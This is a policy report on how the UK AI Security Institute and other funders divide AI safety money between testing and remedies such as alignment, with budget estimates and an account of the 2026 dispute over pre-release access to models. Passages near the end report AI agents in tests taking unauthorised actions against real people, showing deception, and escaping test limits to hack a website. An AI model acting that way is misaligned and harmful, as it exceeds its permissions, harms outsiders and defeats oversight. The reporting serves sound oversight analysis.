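# Testing or alignment research: how governments divide public money for AI safety

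## What testing and alignment research are, and how their budgets are counted

AI safety is the study of how to prevent harm from advanced AI systems. The harm may come from people misusing a system, or from a system acting against the wishes of its developers or users. Since 2023 several governments have set up institutes to work on it, including Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The institutes spend their money on both finding out what AI systems can do and finding ways to make them safer. Most of them started with the first. Researchers and advisers now disagree about whether that was the right use of the money, and about how to spend the next round of it.

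A finance ministry with 100 million to spend on AI safety might receive two proposals. One team wants to hire engineers to test every major AI model before it goes on sale in the country. The other wants to pay university researchers to study how to train models that do what people ask of them. Either team could use the whole sum, and nobody at the ministry has the expertise to have written either proposal. The ministry can split the money in any proportion, but first it has to know which work counts as testing and which counts as alignment research.

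### The basic terms

The difference between testing and alignment research is easier to see in a familiar product, such as an AI assistant that reads its owner's email, drafts replies and occasionally pays bills.

Evaluation, or testing, means measuring what an AI system can do, how it tends to behave and how well its safeguards hold. A tester might send an AI email assistant 500 emails, 50 of which contain a hidden instruction to forward the owner's bank details to a stranger, and count how often the assistant obeys. Pre-deployment testing is the same work done before the developer releases the model to the public.

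Evaluation infrastructure is the staff, software, secure computing, test environments and model access that let the tester repeat that test on another model. For the email test, this means a fake mailbox, a program that scores the replies, someone to maintain both, and an agreement with the developer for early access to the model.

Alignment research is work on methods that make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. An alignment researcher would look for a way to train the assistant to stick to its owner's request whatever a stranger writes to it, and to report a failed payment as failed.

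A remedy is any method that lowers a risk once somebody has found it, including alignment methods, safeguards against misuse and security fixes. For example, the mail program could block every outgoing message that contains an account number. This remedy involves no alignment research, and the assistant would still obey the stranger, but the message would not be sent.

### What the money buys, and how soon

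Testing money goes mostly on staff. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. It also needs secure offices, because testers who get a model to help with a cyberattack or a pathogen produce dangerous documents, and because developers will not hand an unreleased model to an office with ordinary security. A government can pay for the staff and offices, but it needs the developer's agreement to access a model unless the law compels the developer to provide it. AISI gets access to models before deployment by collaborating closely with the companies.

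Money for alignment research is mostly spent outside the funding organisation. It pays for grants, researchers' salaries and the computing for experiments, such as training two versions of a small model in different ways and comparing how they behave. The funder itself can have very few staff. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of who gives money in the field, lists one private fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, that has made more than 150 grants since September 2023 with about one full-time employee. A ministry could not run a testing team with so few people, but a handful of officials could run a modest grant programme if outside experts judged the applications.

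Testing also produces results faster than alignment research. Once a testing team has its tools and access, it can report on a new model in days or weeks, with the release date as its deadline. Building such a team from nothing probably takes most of a year. Research grants take longer to produce results. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a private funder not bound by government procurement rules, closed its main 2026 round to applicants on 22 April and published its recommendations on 30 September, according to Manifund. Applicants therefore waited more than five months to learn whether they were likely to get any money. Researchers then have to hire people, run experiments and write up their findings, and a developer has to adopt a method before it makes any product safer. Some projects will produce nothing usable. For the others, a few years from budget to changed product seems a fair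 expectation, although AI systems that carry out research themselves may shorten it.

A ministry that reviews its spending after 18 months will therefore find many reports from testing and only a few early papers from alignment research. That difference is weak evidence of which was the better use of money.

### The two positions

People who favour testing argue that a government that can measure AI systems itself gets early warning of danger and a legitimate basis for acting at all. They say it also gains leverage, meaning it can change what a developer does by law, by agreement or by publishing findings.

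Critics argue that measuring a risk does not remove it if there is no remedy. Because testing institutes already exist, these critics expect the next pound or dollar to do more good if it is spent on finding remedies. Their argument is about marginal value, meaning what additional money would achieve, rather than the average value of all the money spent so far.

### Why nobody can read the split off a budget

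Institutes do not keep separate accounts for testing and alignment research. They have little reason to, and several of the field's main activities would fit in either.

Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model as it computes an answer, can be either testing or alignment research. A researcher who learns to recognise the internal pattern that accompanies a false answer has developed a way to test models. If the researcher then suppresses the pattern and the model gives fewer false answers, the project has become alignment research, possibly within the same month and on the same grant.

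Red-teaming is also hard to classify as either testing or alignment research. Red-teamers deliberately attack a model to find its weak points, then list the attacks that worked. The list is a measurement, but developers commonly use such lists to train the next version of the model, so it also helps fix the weaknesses it records.

Safeguard testing is a form of measurement, but it can also contribute to remedies. A tester who breaks a filter usually knows better than anyone how to fix it, and an institute on good terms with the developer will pass that knowledge on. Standards work can fall into either category. A standard that specifies how to test a model counts as measurement, while one that specifies what protections a model must have counts as a remedy. Many standards do both in successive chapters.

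The AI Security Institute lists research areas that include both measurement and the search for remedies. Under cyber misuse, it measures how much AI systems can help with attacks, and under safeguards, how effective current protections are. Under control, it looks for ways people can oversee and restrain a system that is somewhat misaligned. Under alignment, it asks how reliably AI systems behave as intended "and how can we improve this", so that area includes both kinds of work the ministry is choosing between.

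AISI lists priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing separately from its £66 million a year. A comparison of institutes' annual budgets alone would omit such computing access, and would not show whether testers or alignment researchers used it.

Outsiders have had the same difficulty counting safety work inside companies. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a post from January 2026, measures the share by counting publications. The post warns that its count is accurate but has a dubious connection to what one actually wants to know. The warning is fair, because a team may publish a lot on cheap projects and nothing on expensive ones.

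*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way to verify a slowdown of AI development, which requires separating research that makes models more capable from everything else. Each company would log every job it runs, with the hours of chip time and a description, and then sort the jobs by an explicit rule. One supplement discusses where to draw the line, and another discusses how companies might cheat. Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version would fail if a company had a motive to mislabel its work, but they think stronger auditing could reduce the error to about 6%. A public institute has less to gain from mislabelling than a company under a slowdown agreement, but one criticized for neglecting remedies can still improve its figures by relabelling a testing project as alignment research.

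### A three-way counting rule

Sorting projects by what they promise to deliver avoids most of these problems. Each project is classified by whether the funder would have a finding, a method, or both if it succeeded completely.

- Measurement: the project promises findings about AI systems, or tools for getting such findings. All evaluation infrastructure counts here.
- Remedies: the project promises a method that lowers a risk. Alignment research counts here, and so do safeguards and security fixes.
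- Both: the project promises findings and methods, and the funder does not publish how the money divides between them.

Every experiment measures something, so an alignment project that tests its own method still counts as a remedy. An evaluation counts as measurement even if a developer later uses the result to fix a model. Rent, management and shared computing go under "both" unless the institute reports who used them. The total excludes briefings for ministers and courses for newcomers, which serve neither purpose directly.

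When some projects cover both measurement and remedies, it is better to report the share spent on remedies as a range. If an institute spends M on measurement, R on remedies and B on projects that do both, and T is the sum of the three, the share for remedies lies between R/T and (R + B)/T. For example, if the ministry spends 50 of its 100 million on measurement, 20 million on remedies and 30 million on mixed projects, remedies receive between 20% and 50% of the money. Splitting the mixed money evenly would give 35%, but there is no reason to think that half is right. When B is large, the range is too wide to be much use, and the institute would have to publish more detail to narrow it.

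Inspect is an open-source tool from the AI Security Institute for running evaluations. It counts as measurement under the rule, and would even if all its users were alignment researchers.

AISI leads the Alignment Project, a grant fund for alignment research. It counts under remedies, even if some grantees spend part of their money on measuring. The fund holds over £27 million, but this should not all be counted as government spending, because the backers include philanthropists and companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Manifund notes that no figures for the individual backers are public.

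This report counts AISI's in-house alignment research under "both" because its own research question has two parts. A published breakdown of staff time between the two parts would be enough to reclassify it.

One weakness of the rule is that it depends on funders to describe each project's purpose accurately. It also doesn't measure quality, so a million spent on a useless test counts the same as a million spent on a good one.

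### How small the public sums are

Private money for AI safety comes from philanthropists and from the AI companies themselves. The largest philanthropic funder by a wide margin is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. In 2025 it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field, according to Manifund. At about $1.30 to the pound, that is four times AISI's annual budget. In July 2026 Coefficient announced a $160 million grant to a new research organisation named Resolution, nearly twice AISI's annual budget. Private funding is also hard to track, partly because Coefficient's public database omits the Resolution grant. The field's funders also give to one another, so adding up their spending would count some money twice.

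Company spending is even harder to see, but there is now one usable estimate. In September 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposed that companies disclose how they allocate their computing, among other things. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

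The company's filing for its stock market listing allows a rough conversion into dollars. Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and most of it went to research and development (Downing 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Since "most" means more than half, research computing cost between about $4.5 billion and $8.9 billion. If the July week was typical of the half-year before it, six percent of that is between about $270 million and $530 million in six months.

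That assumption is far from certain, and the result excludes salaries. Anthropic also cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing than training frontier models, so the percentage does not show the company's whole effort on safety, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The 6% also does not separate testing from alignment research, so all of it would have to go under "both" in the three-way rule.

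Still, the order of magnitude is clear enough. Even the low end, which covers one company's safety computing, is about six times what AISI has to spend in half a year. The ministry's 100 million, taken as dollars, would have paid for five to ten weeks of that computing. Anthropic's spending has risen steeply since. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

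## The UK AI Security Institute's budget

AISI has a budget of £60 million for the financial year 2026-27, down from £66 million in 2025-26, though it still advertises £66 million a year. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, which should more than reverse the cut, although it is unclear which years the money covers. There seems to be no published split of the budget between testing and remedies, so any split has to be estimated.

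### What AISI receives each year

AISI grew out of a small taskforce of experts. The government promised the taskforce £100 million in 2023 to study the most advanced AI models, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in the run-up to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November.

The accounts do not show when the team spent the £100 million. AISI belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and DSIT's *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26*, a late revision of the department's budget for Parliament, lists no AISI research spending for 2024-25. DSIT says this is because AISI was only established at the start of 2025-26. That cannot be literally true, since AISI was announcing research grants in May 2024. DSIT probably recorded the earlier spending under another programme and gave AISI its own line in the accounts in April 2025.

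From then on the budget is well documented. In April 2025 DSIT gave AISI £66 million for the year ahead (DSIT 2025). In June then Chancellor Rachel Reeves pledged £240 million in her spending review, according to *UK spending review* by the law firm Pinsent Masons. In its October 2025 research plans, DSIT spread that sum over four years, at £60 million a year from 2026-27 to 2029-30 (DSIT 2025). Later in the financial year DSIT raised the 2025-26 figure to £69 million. It then confirmed £60 million for 2026-27, £9 million (13%) less than the year before (DSIT 2026).

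| Financial year (April to March) | AISI's budget | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2023-24 | No separate figure; the taskforce's £100 million dates from this period | – |
| 2024-25 | No separate figure | DSIT, Supplementary Estimate |
| 2025-26 | £66 million, later £69 million | DSIT, April 2025; DSIT, Supplementary Estimate |
| 2026-27 | £60 million | DSIT, May 2026 |
| 2027-28 to 2029-30 | £60 million a year (planned) | DSIT, October 2025 |

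Secondary sources put AISI's budget at about £50 million or about £66 million a year. The higher figure matches DSIT's original plan for 2025-26. DSIT's figures since April 2025 have all been above £50 million. The lower figure may come from dividing the taskforce's £100 million by two years, or from spreading the £240 million over five years instead of four, which gives £48 million, but both explanations are guesses.

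The £240 million Reeves announced was a small cut in real terms, though it sounded like growth. DSIT said in a footnote that the money was to "maintain current operations". Months earlier the junior technology minister, Feryal Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, had told Parliament that the government was committed to "supporting and growing" AISI. With inflation at 2% a year, £60 million in 2029-30 will buy what £56.5 million buys now. AISI's workload is unlikely to shrink too. By the time DSIT (2026) published its annual report in July, AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, and developers keep releasing new ones.

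HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, calls the £120 million "additional", so it presumably comes on top of the £240 million. The Treasury's entry for AISI doesn't say which years the money covers. The government treats research as capital spending and has set DSIT's capital budgets up to 2029-30, so that year is the natural end point. If AISI receives the money evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, it will have £100 million a year. If the money also covers the current year, the average is £90 million. Either would be a large rise from £69 million. Spreading the money over two years instead would give AISI £120 million a year, followed by a sharp drop.

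### From testing to "solutions"

AISI funded work on remedies fairly early, mostly by outside researchers. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*, the government announced the Systemic AI Safety Grants at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. The grants, worth up to £8.5 million, were for research on how to protect society from the effects of AI. Clark (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, put the limit at £200,000 per project, so the full sum would fund 42 grants of the maximum size. The scheme was meant to understand risks and to reduce them, so it counts under "both" in the three-way rule.

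In February 2025 the government gave the institute its present name and narrowed its remit. Peter Kyle (2025), then Secretary of State at DSIT, explained the change in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. AISI would work on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would leave bias and freedom of speech to other parts of the department. Kyle also told AISI to take a leading role in testing models wherever they came from, and set up a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office.

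Nearly everything in Kyle's letter is about understanding risks. In it, he warned that future risks might come from the models themselves, which is the problem alignment research addresses, as well as from people misusing them, but he did not instruct AISI to work on a solution.

AISI's research agenda appeared ten weeks later and went further. *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), a summary by the technology trade association techUK, lists three priorities: the main risk areas, better evaluations, and technical solutions through alignment and control. A control measure might be a second system that checks an AI agent's actions before they take effect. AISI already had a control team, which had just published work on such measures.

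The agenda also drew on the Challenge Fund, a second grant scheme that AISI launched in March 2025. According to techUK, the fund pays for research on preventing misuse, on testing how well systems resist it, and on controls that let people step in when a system goes wrong. techUK gives no amount. The fund covers methods as well as findings, so it also belongs under "both".

Ministers and AISI have since described developing remedies for AI risks as part of AISI's ordinary work. Clark told Parliament in July 2025 that AISI researches risks and also "develops potential risk mitigations" (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*). AISI's website now lists "advancing solutions like safeguards, alignment, and control" alongside the evaluation of risks. AISI also leads the Alignment Project.

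The Treasury's description of the new £120 million is closer to the older remit. The money is to keep Britain at "the forefront of understanding AI capabilities and risks through its testing and research". The Treasury says AISI will test new systems and develop "technical standards to ensure risks are mitigated". It does not list alignment as a purpose, nor does it list control and safeguards, unless it meant to include those two under research or standards.

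A few lines of a press notice are weak evidence of how AISI will divide the money. A Treasury official explaining AISI to the public will naturally mention testing, because it is easier to explain than alignment. The wording allows AISI to spend a good part of the money on alignment but does not require it to, so Parliament would have no commitment to hold it to.

### An estimate of the split

None of the DSIT budget documents cited above divides AISI's money by activity. The research plans and both Estimates give AISI a single line. Clark's answers to Parliament describe AISI's remit but don't give amounts for its parts. AISI and DSIT both report more than 100 technical staff, but neither breaks that number down by team.

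A headcount by team would help show how the institute divides its budget, but it would not be enough. Dividing £60 million by 100 people gives £600,000 each, far more than a government researcher earns. Much of the budget must therefore go on other staff, computing, contractors and grants, which may not be spread across the teams in the same way as the researchers.

The estimate below is for 2026-27 and leaves out the new £120 million. Its first three steps rely on assumptions about amounts that AISI does not publish.

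1. AISI's policy staff brief ministers, which the counting rule excludes. The estimate assumes that this costs a tenth of the budget, or £6 million, which leaves £54 million to count.
2. Management, offices and shared computing, which go under "both", might take a quarter of the budget, or £15 million.
3. The AI Security Institute advertises more than £15 million in grants, with no dates and no list of the schemes included. Spread over three years, that is £5 million a year. It also goes under "both".
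4. The remaining £34 million pays for in-house research. AISI's website gives seven examples of research areas, and Kyle's letter adds chemical and biological misuse and criminal misuse. With no information on their relative size, each of the nine areas gets an equal share of about £3.8 million.
5. Five areas count as measurement: cyber misuse, chemical and biological misuse, criminal misuse, autonomy and human influence. Autonomy covers whether an AI system can copy itself or evade control, and human influence covers how AI could change people's views.
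6. Two areas count as remedies: control, and societal resilience, which looks for ways to help society cope with AI.
7. Alignment and safeguards count as "both". AISI's question about safeguards is how well existing ones work, which is measurement, but it also lists safeguards among its solutions.

| Item | Measurement (£m) | Remedies (£m) | Both (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management, offices, shared computing | – | – | 15.0 |
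| Grants to outside researchers | – | – | 5.0 |
| Five measurement areas | 18.9 | – | – |
| Control and societal resilience | – | 7.6 | – |
| Alignment and safeguards | – | – | 7.6 |
| Total | 18.9 | 7.6 | 27.6 |

The totals add up to £54 million, apart from rounding. Remedies therefore receive between 14% (7.6 / 54), if none of the mixed money goes to them, and 65% ((7.6 + 27.6) / 54), if all of it does. That range is too wide to be very informative, but over half of the mixed money is overheads, namely rent and computing. It seems reasonable to assume that these are divided in the same proportions as the research they support. If so, they can be left out, and remedies receive between 19% and 52% of the remaining £39 million.

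The assumption of equal shares in step 4 is the weakest part of this estimate. AISI began as a testing organisation, so its measurement teams may well be larger than the others. If each measurement area costs twice as much as each of the other areas, the range for remedies falls to between 12% and 38%. If each costs half as much, the range is 27% to 66%. If the £15 million in grants is all alignment money, the lower end of the main range rises from 19% to 32%.

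A fair guess is that AISI now spends between a fifth and a half of its budget on remedies. Alignment research is one part of that spending, and probably a small one.

How AISI uses the £120 million could matter more than any of these details. Suppose it gets an extra £40 million a year for three years and its existing budget stays the same. The share for remedies would fall to between 10% and 25% if all the new money went to measurement, and rise to between 60% and 76% if it all went to remedies. AISI will presumably choose something in between, and it could easily publish the split when it does.

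### What the testing found about open-weight models

The measurement money pays for work such as AISI's tracking of the cyber abilities of leading models, which began in 2023. In 2026, AISI published a comparison of open-weight and closed models. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computers and modify it. The developer of a closed model keeps the model private and offers it to customers as a service, so the developer can block dangerous requests or close an account.

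Testers measure the gap by giving open and closed models the same tasks and finding the older closed model whose results the new open model matches. The gap is the time between their release dates. For example, if an open model released in June does as well as the best closed model from January, it is five months behind.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent open models from Chinese developers, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The tests included specific cyber tasks and attacks on simulated networks, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The Decoder also reported that this was AISI's first public measurement of the gap.

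The gap is useful to know because it serves as a warning period. When a closed model first becomes able to carry out a new type of attack, its developer can limit who uses that ability. Once an open model can do the same some months later, nobody controls access. The Decoder reports that open models are also much cheaper to run and that users can easily get around their safeguards. A bank or hospital that once had most of a year to prepare for a new type of attack may now have only a few months.

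The two ranges overlap between 6 and 7 months, so the change could be smaller than the difference between their midpoints, 8 months and 5.5 months. Comparing midpoints also means little when the 2026 figure comes from two models. A July 2026 test by AISI and CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, also shows that open developers have not caught up. The two centres tested Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to release openly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it performed well below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks. That result is compatible with a gap of 4 to 7 months, because frontier models have improved quickly over periods that short.

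Outsiders could have done some of this work, since anyone can download the open models and pay to use most of the closed ones. But AISI has given comparable tests to successive models for three years, and it often sees closed models before their release. It needed the older results to tell that the gap was shrinking.

Better alignment would do little to reduce this risk, because people who download an open model can override its developer's training by training it further. The obvious remedy is to find and fix software weaknesses before attackers do.

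### The rest of the October 2026 package

The government put slightly more new money, £130 million, into that kind of cyber defence than into AISI. According to The Next Web's *UK puts £130m into AI cyber defence in a £600m+ AI package* (2026), £60 million will go to a National Cyber Shield to defend critical infrastructure with AI agents, including a £25 million fund for British AI and security companies. The other £70 million will set up a National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre, which will use AI tools to look for weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy.

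The announcement came days after the PHP2Shell flaws in widely used web software took government websites across Europe offline. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had told the BBC that AI tools had found 500 previously unknown flaws in parts of the British public sector. The new centre will be worth its £70 million only if the owners of the faulty systems have the staff to fix the flaws it finds. The Next Web notes that the Treasury gave no date for deploying the new tools and did not explain how far they will act without human oversight.

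HM Treasury is putting £165 million into biosecurity. Of that, £100 million will go to a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and £65 million to disease surveillance and medical countermeasures, such as drugs for the most dangerous pathogens. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. At face value, that is up to twice the government's contribution, but the credits presumably cost the companies less than that.

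The cyber and biosecurity money comes to £295 million, about two and a half times AISI's £120 million. Almost all of it counts as spending on remedies if the term includes anything that reduces the harm from a misused AI system. But much of it would be just as useful if AI didn't exist. For example, a laboratory that detects a new virus early helps whether the virus spread from an animal or a terrorist made it with a chatbot's help. Only some of the £295 million is therefore AI safety spending, and there is no good way to tell how much.

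None of the four items on the Treasury's security list mentions alignment. This gives some basis for the criticism that the package neglects alignment, although the government also funds it through other channels. The package does pay for more than measurement. It includes a lot of money for remedies, mostly defences that protect people and computers from what AI systems might do.

City AM's *Budget 2026* (2026) reports that the Chancellor, John Healey, announced a £40 million National Agentic Security Unit in the Budget on 28 October. Its task is to detect AI systems that are operating outside their intended controls and to respond to incidents, which is closer to the problem of misaligned AI than the previous items are. City AM describes the unit as a new measure in the Budget speech, which would explain why it is not on the Treasury's list of 24 October.

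The unit counts as "both" under the counting rule because it will monitor AI agents as well as stop them. Its funding will be a third the size of AISI's new funding. The unit will deal with agents that are already out of control, whereas AISI's control and alignment researchers work on preventing that.

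## Does testing give governments leverage? Britain and the EU in 2026

Supporters of testing expect it to give governments leverage over the companies that build AI systems, but that takes both testers and a law that gives them access to models. In 2026 Britain had a large team of testers but no such law, while the EU had the law but had spent little on testing. The best-documented case of a government delaying a model's release comes from the United States, where the delay began before officials had finished their tests.

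### The argument in four steps

The case for leverage rests on four claims, and British ministers and officials made versions of all of them in 2026.

1. A government that tests models before their release learns of dangers early. A government minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI had received two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, before their release and had used them to identify risks in advance.
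2. A testing institute keeps experts inside government. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, his speech as AI minister on 12 October, argued that protecting the public takes institutions with deep expertise as well as laws.
3. The government does not have to take a developer's word. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published the same day, ministers promised support for AI verification, a young field that checks companies' claims about how they have built and tested their systems.
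4. A government with its own evidence can explain to the public why it is making a rule or taking emergency action. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said in September that AISI's work would keep policy "grounded in the evidence", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, a Press Association story.

A government needs access to the model for early warning and independent checks, and it needs results it is willing to publish to justify action publicly. Even then, the developer needs a reason to respond, such as a law, a valuable contract or fear of bad publicity.

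Narayan illustrated his argument with the factory inspectors of 1833. Earlier laws to protect children who worked in mills had achieved little because the state had no way to enforce them. Parliament then created an inspectorate, which at first had four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan called this a modest beginning that established an important principle.

The Factory Act of 1833 gave factory inspectors a right to enter a mill while it was working. AISI has no equivalent right. When an MP asked in October 2025 about making such tests compulsory, Narayan replied in a written answer that AISI worked in "voluntary collaboration" with developers. Britain has hired inspectors for AI before passing a law for them to enforce, the reverse of its position in 1833, when it had factory laws but lacked inspectors.

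That order has some merit. Developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access to their models because it is a regulator, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. An institute that cannot punish developers may well get more access, at least while they want its help.

### What early access gave Britain

In April 2026 AISI tested an early version of Mythos, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations because it is good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

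The same month, the ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned British businesses in *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* that new models could do work that had previously required rare expertise. Quinn reported for the technology site Digit that they cited AISI tests in which the cyber abilities of AI systems were doubling every four months, faster than previously thought.

This is a fair example of testing giving a government a basis for speaking out. The ministers could cite their own institute's measurements instead of having to repeat a company's claims about how powerful its product was. But they were writing to the likely victims of attacks, who have their own reasons to improve their security, and the letter put no pressure on Anthropic.

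Secrecy limits how much testing can increase public trust. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Narayan replied in writing that the government does not give a "running commentary" on which models it tests. There may be good commercial reasons for that, but voters cannot judge a rule by tests they never hear about. The government also made an exception in September, when it wanted to show that AISI still had access to OpenAI's models.

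AISI was much more open about an incident in its own tests. In July 2026 it ran a routine cyber evaluation in which several models had access to the live internet and AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of 122 runs, an AI agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and an OpenAI model took the rest. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic, stopped the tests within about an hour and found no evidence of real-world harm.

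The incident supports the case for a public testing body in one respect. AISI published unflattering findings about models from two companies, even though it depends on those companies for access. It had never before seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly without specific prompting. A contractor that relied on the companies' fees might not have published the findings.

However, AISI's own choices made the incident possible. It had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules. Tests of capable agents can create the danger they are meant to measure, so a testing budget has to cover containment too. AISI is adding live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, and it plans a review by METR, an independent evaluator.

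### How AISI lost early access to a model

Some MPs were uneasy about Britain's arrangements before any newspaper reported a problem with access. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, wrote to Narayan about an incident in July, when OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data. In the letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering legal requirements, and how confident it was that developers' own tests before deployment were robust enough.

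Three days later the chair of the business committee complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, wrote that the committee had asked to meet AISI in July and had heard nothing definite until that week, when AISI proposed a date when members would be away. The complaint was not about access to models, but it matters for legitimacy because an institute that supplies the evidence for government action should be easy for Parliament to question.

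By 9 September the Financial Times had reported that Anthropic did not let AISI test its newest model, Mythos 5.1, before launching it on 1 September. It was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Comparable American organisations got access, and British officials feared that American developers were becoming protectionist.

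Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the report at Prime Minister's Questions that day. Andy Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security but said it could also help keep people safer, and noted that he had given Narayan a seat at the cabinet table. In AJ Bell's report of the exchange, he did not explain how Britain would get access to the model. The Cabinet Office told the press that AISI was still working with Anthropic and that the previous week it had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release.

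Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expected more refusals because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He called any British strategy that relies on AISI for more than two years "unserious". Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thought the loss went beyond Britain, since AISI has more capacity than its American counterpart, CAISI. The Next Web collected these reactions and noted the counter-argument that one withheld model might be an exception.

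On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems first and had the right to ask "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, and de Zoete acknowledged that AISI had no access to Anthropic's model.

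The request was in line with an executive order that President Trump had signed on 2 June. The order set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the American government certain models up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The threshold for coverage is secret, as RUSI points out, so a foreign institute cannot know in advance which models it will have to wait for.

### What changed in October

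On 12 October the Cabinet Office announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) described this as a reversal of the American move and noted a Telegraph report that Narayan had lobbied for it. Narayan told Bloomberg that he was "very confident" Britain could test the newest models, but added that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

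The American government had evidently relaxed its request, but the terms are not public. The Cabinet Office named no models, so it is unclear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. It also did not say whether AISI now gets new models at the same time as the American testers or only after they finish. There is no sign of a formal agreement that would bind the companies or a future White House.

It is also unclear why Anthropic withheld the model. Early accounts, including *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026), described it as the company's decision. The later reports suggest that Anthropic was following a White House request, but they give no date for the request, which may have come after the launch. Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement that it was coordinating with the American government to widen access to international partners,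 which fits an earlier understanding between the two. AISI had published its findings about Mythos 5 only weeks before, but no public evidence connects the two events.

It is also unclear why AISI was able to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, since the senior official described the policy as covering every new frontier model. American testers may have finished with it by then. How often Anthropic refused is uncertain too. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) counted two occasions within a month, whereas Stan mentions only Mythos 5.1.

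This counts against the argument that testing gives governments leverage. AISI was probably the most capable government tester in the world, but it still lost access, which it recovered through negotiations between governments. AISI's reputation may have helped Narayan make the case, but Britain did not control the decision.

More money for AISI would not have prevented the dispute. The £120 million the government promised twelve days later will pay for tests of closed models only while American companies and the American government cooperate. AISI can always test open-weight models after their release, but by then the developer can no longer withdraw them.

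Narayan's message to developers shows how little he could require of them. He asked them not to release a system if they could not adequately control the risks, and promised to legislate "wherever necessary". The government is considering how companies should report serious AI incidents and near misses, possibly under its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Ministers would then learn more about what had already gone wrong, but AISI would not gain a right to test models before their release.

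### The EU has the powers but few testers

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had powers that AISI lacks over general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and information from a developer, and Article 92 lets it evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

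The Commission can fine a company simply for refusing to give it access for an evaluation. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. By comparison, Anthropic broke no British law by withholding Mythos 5.1 from AISI.

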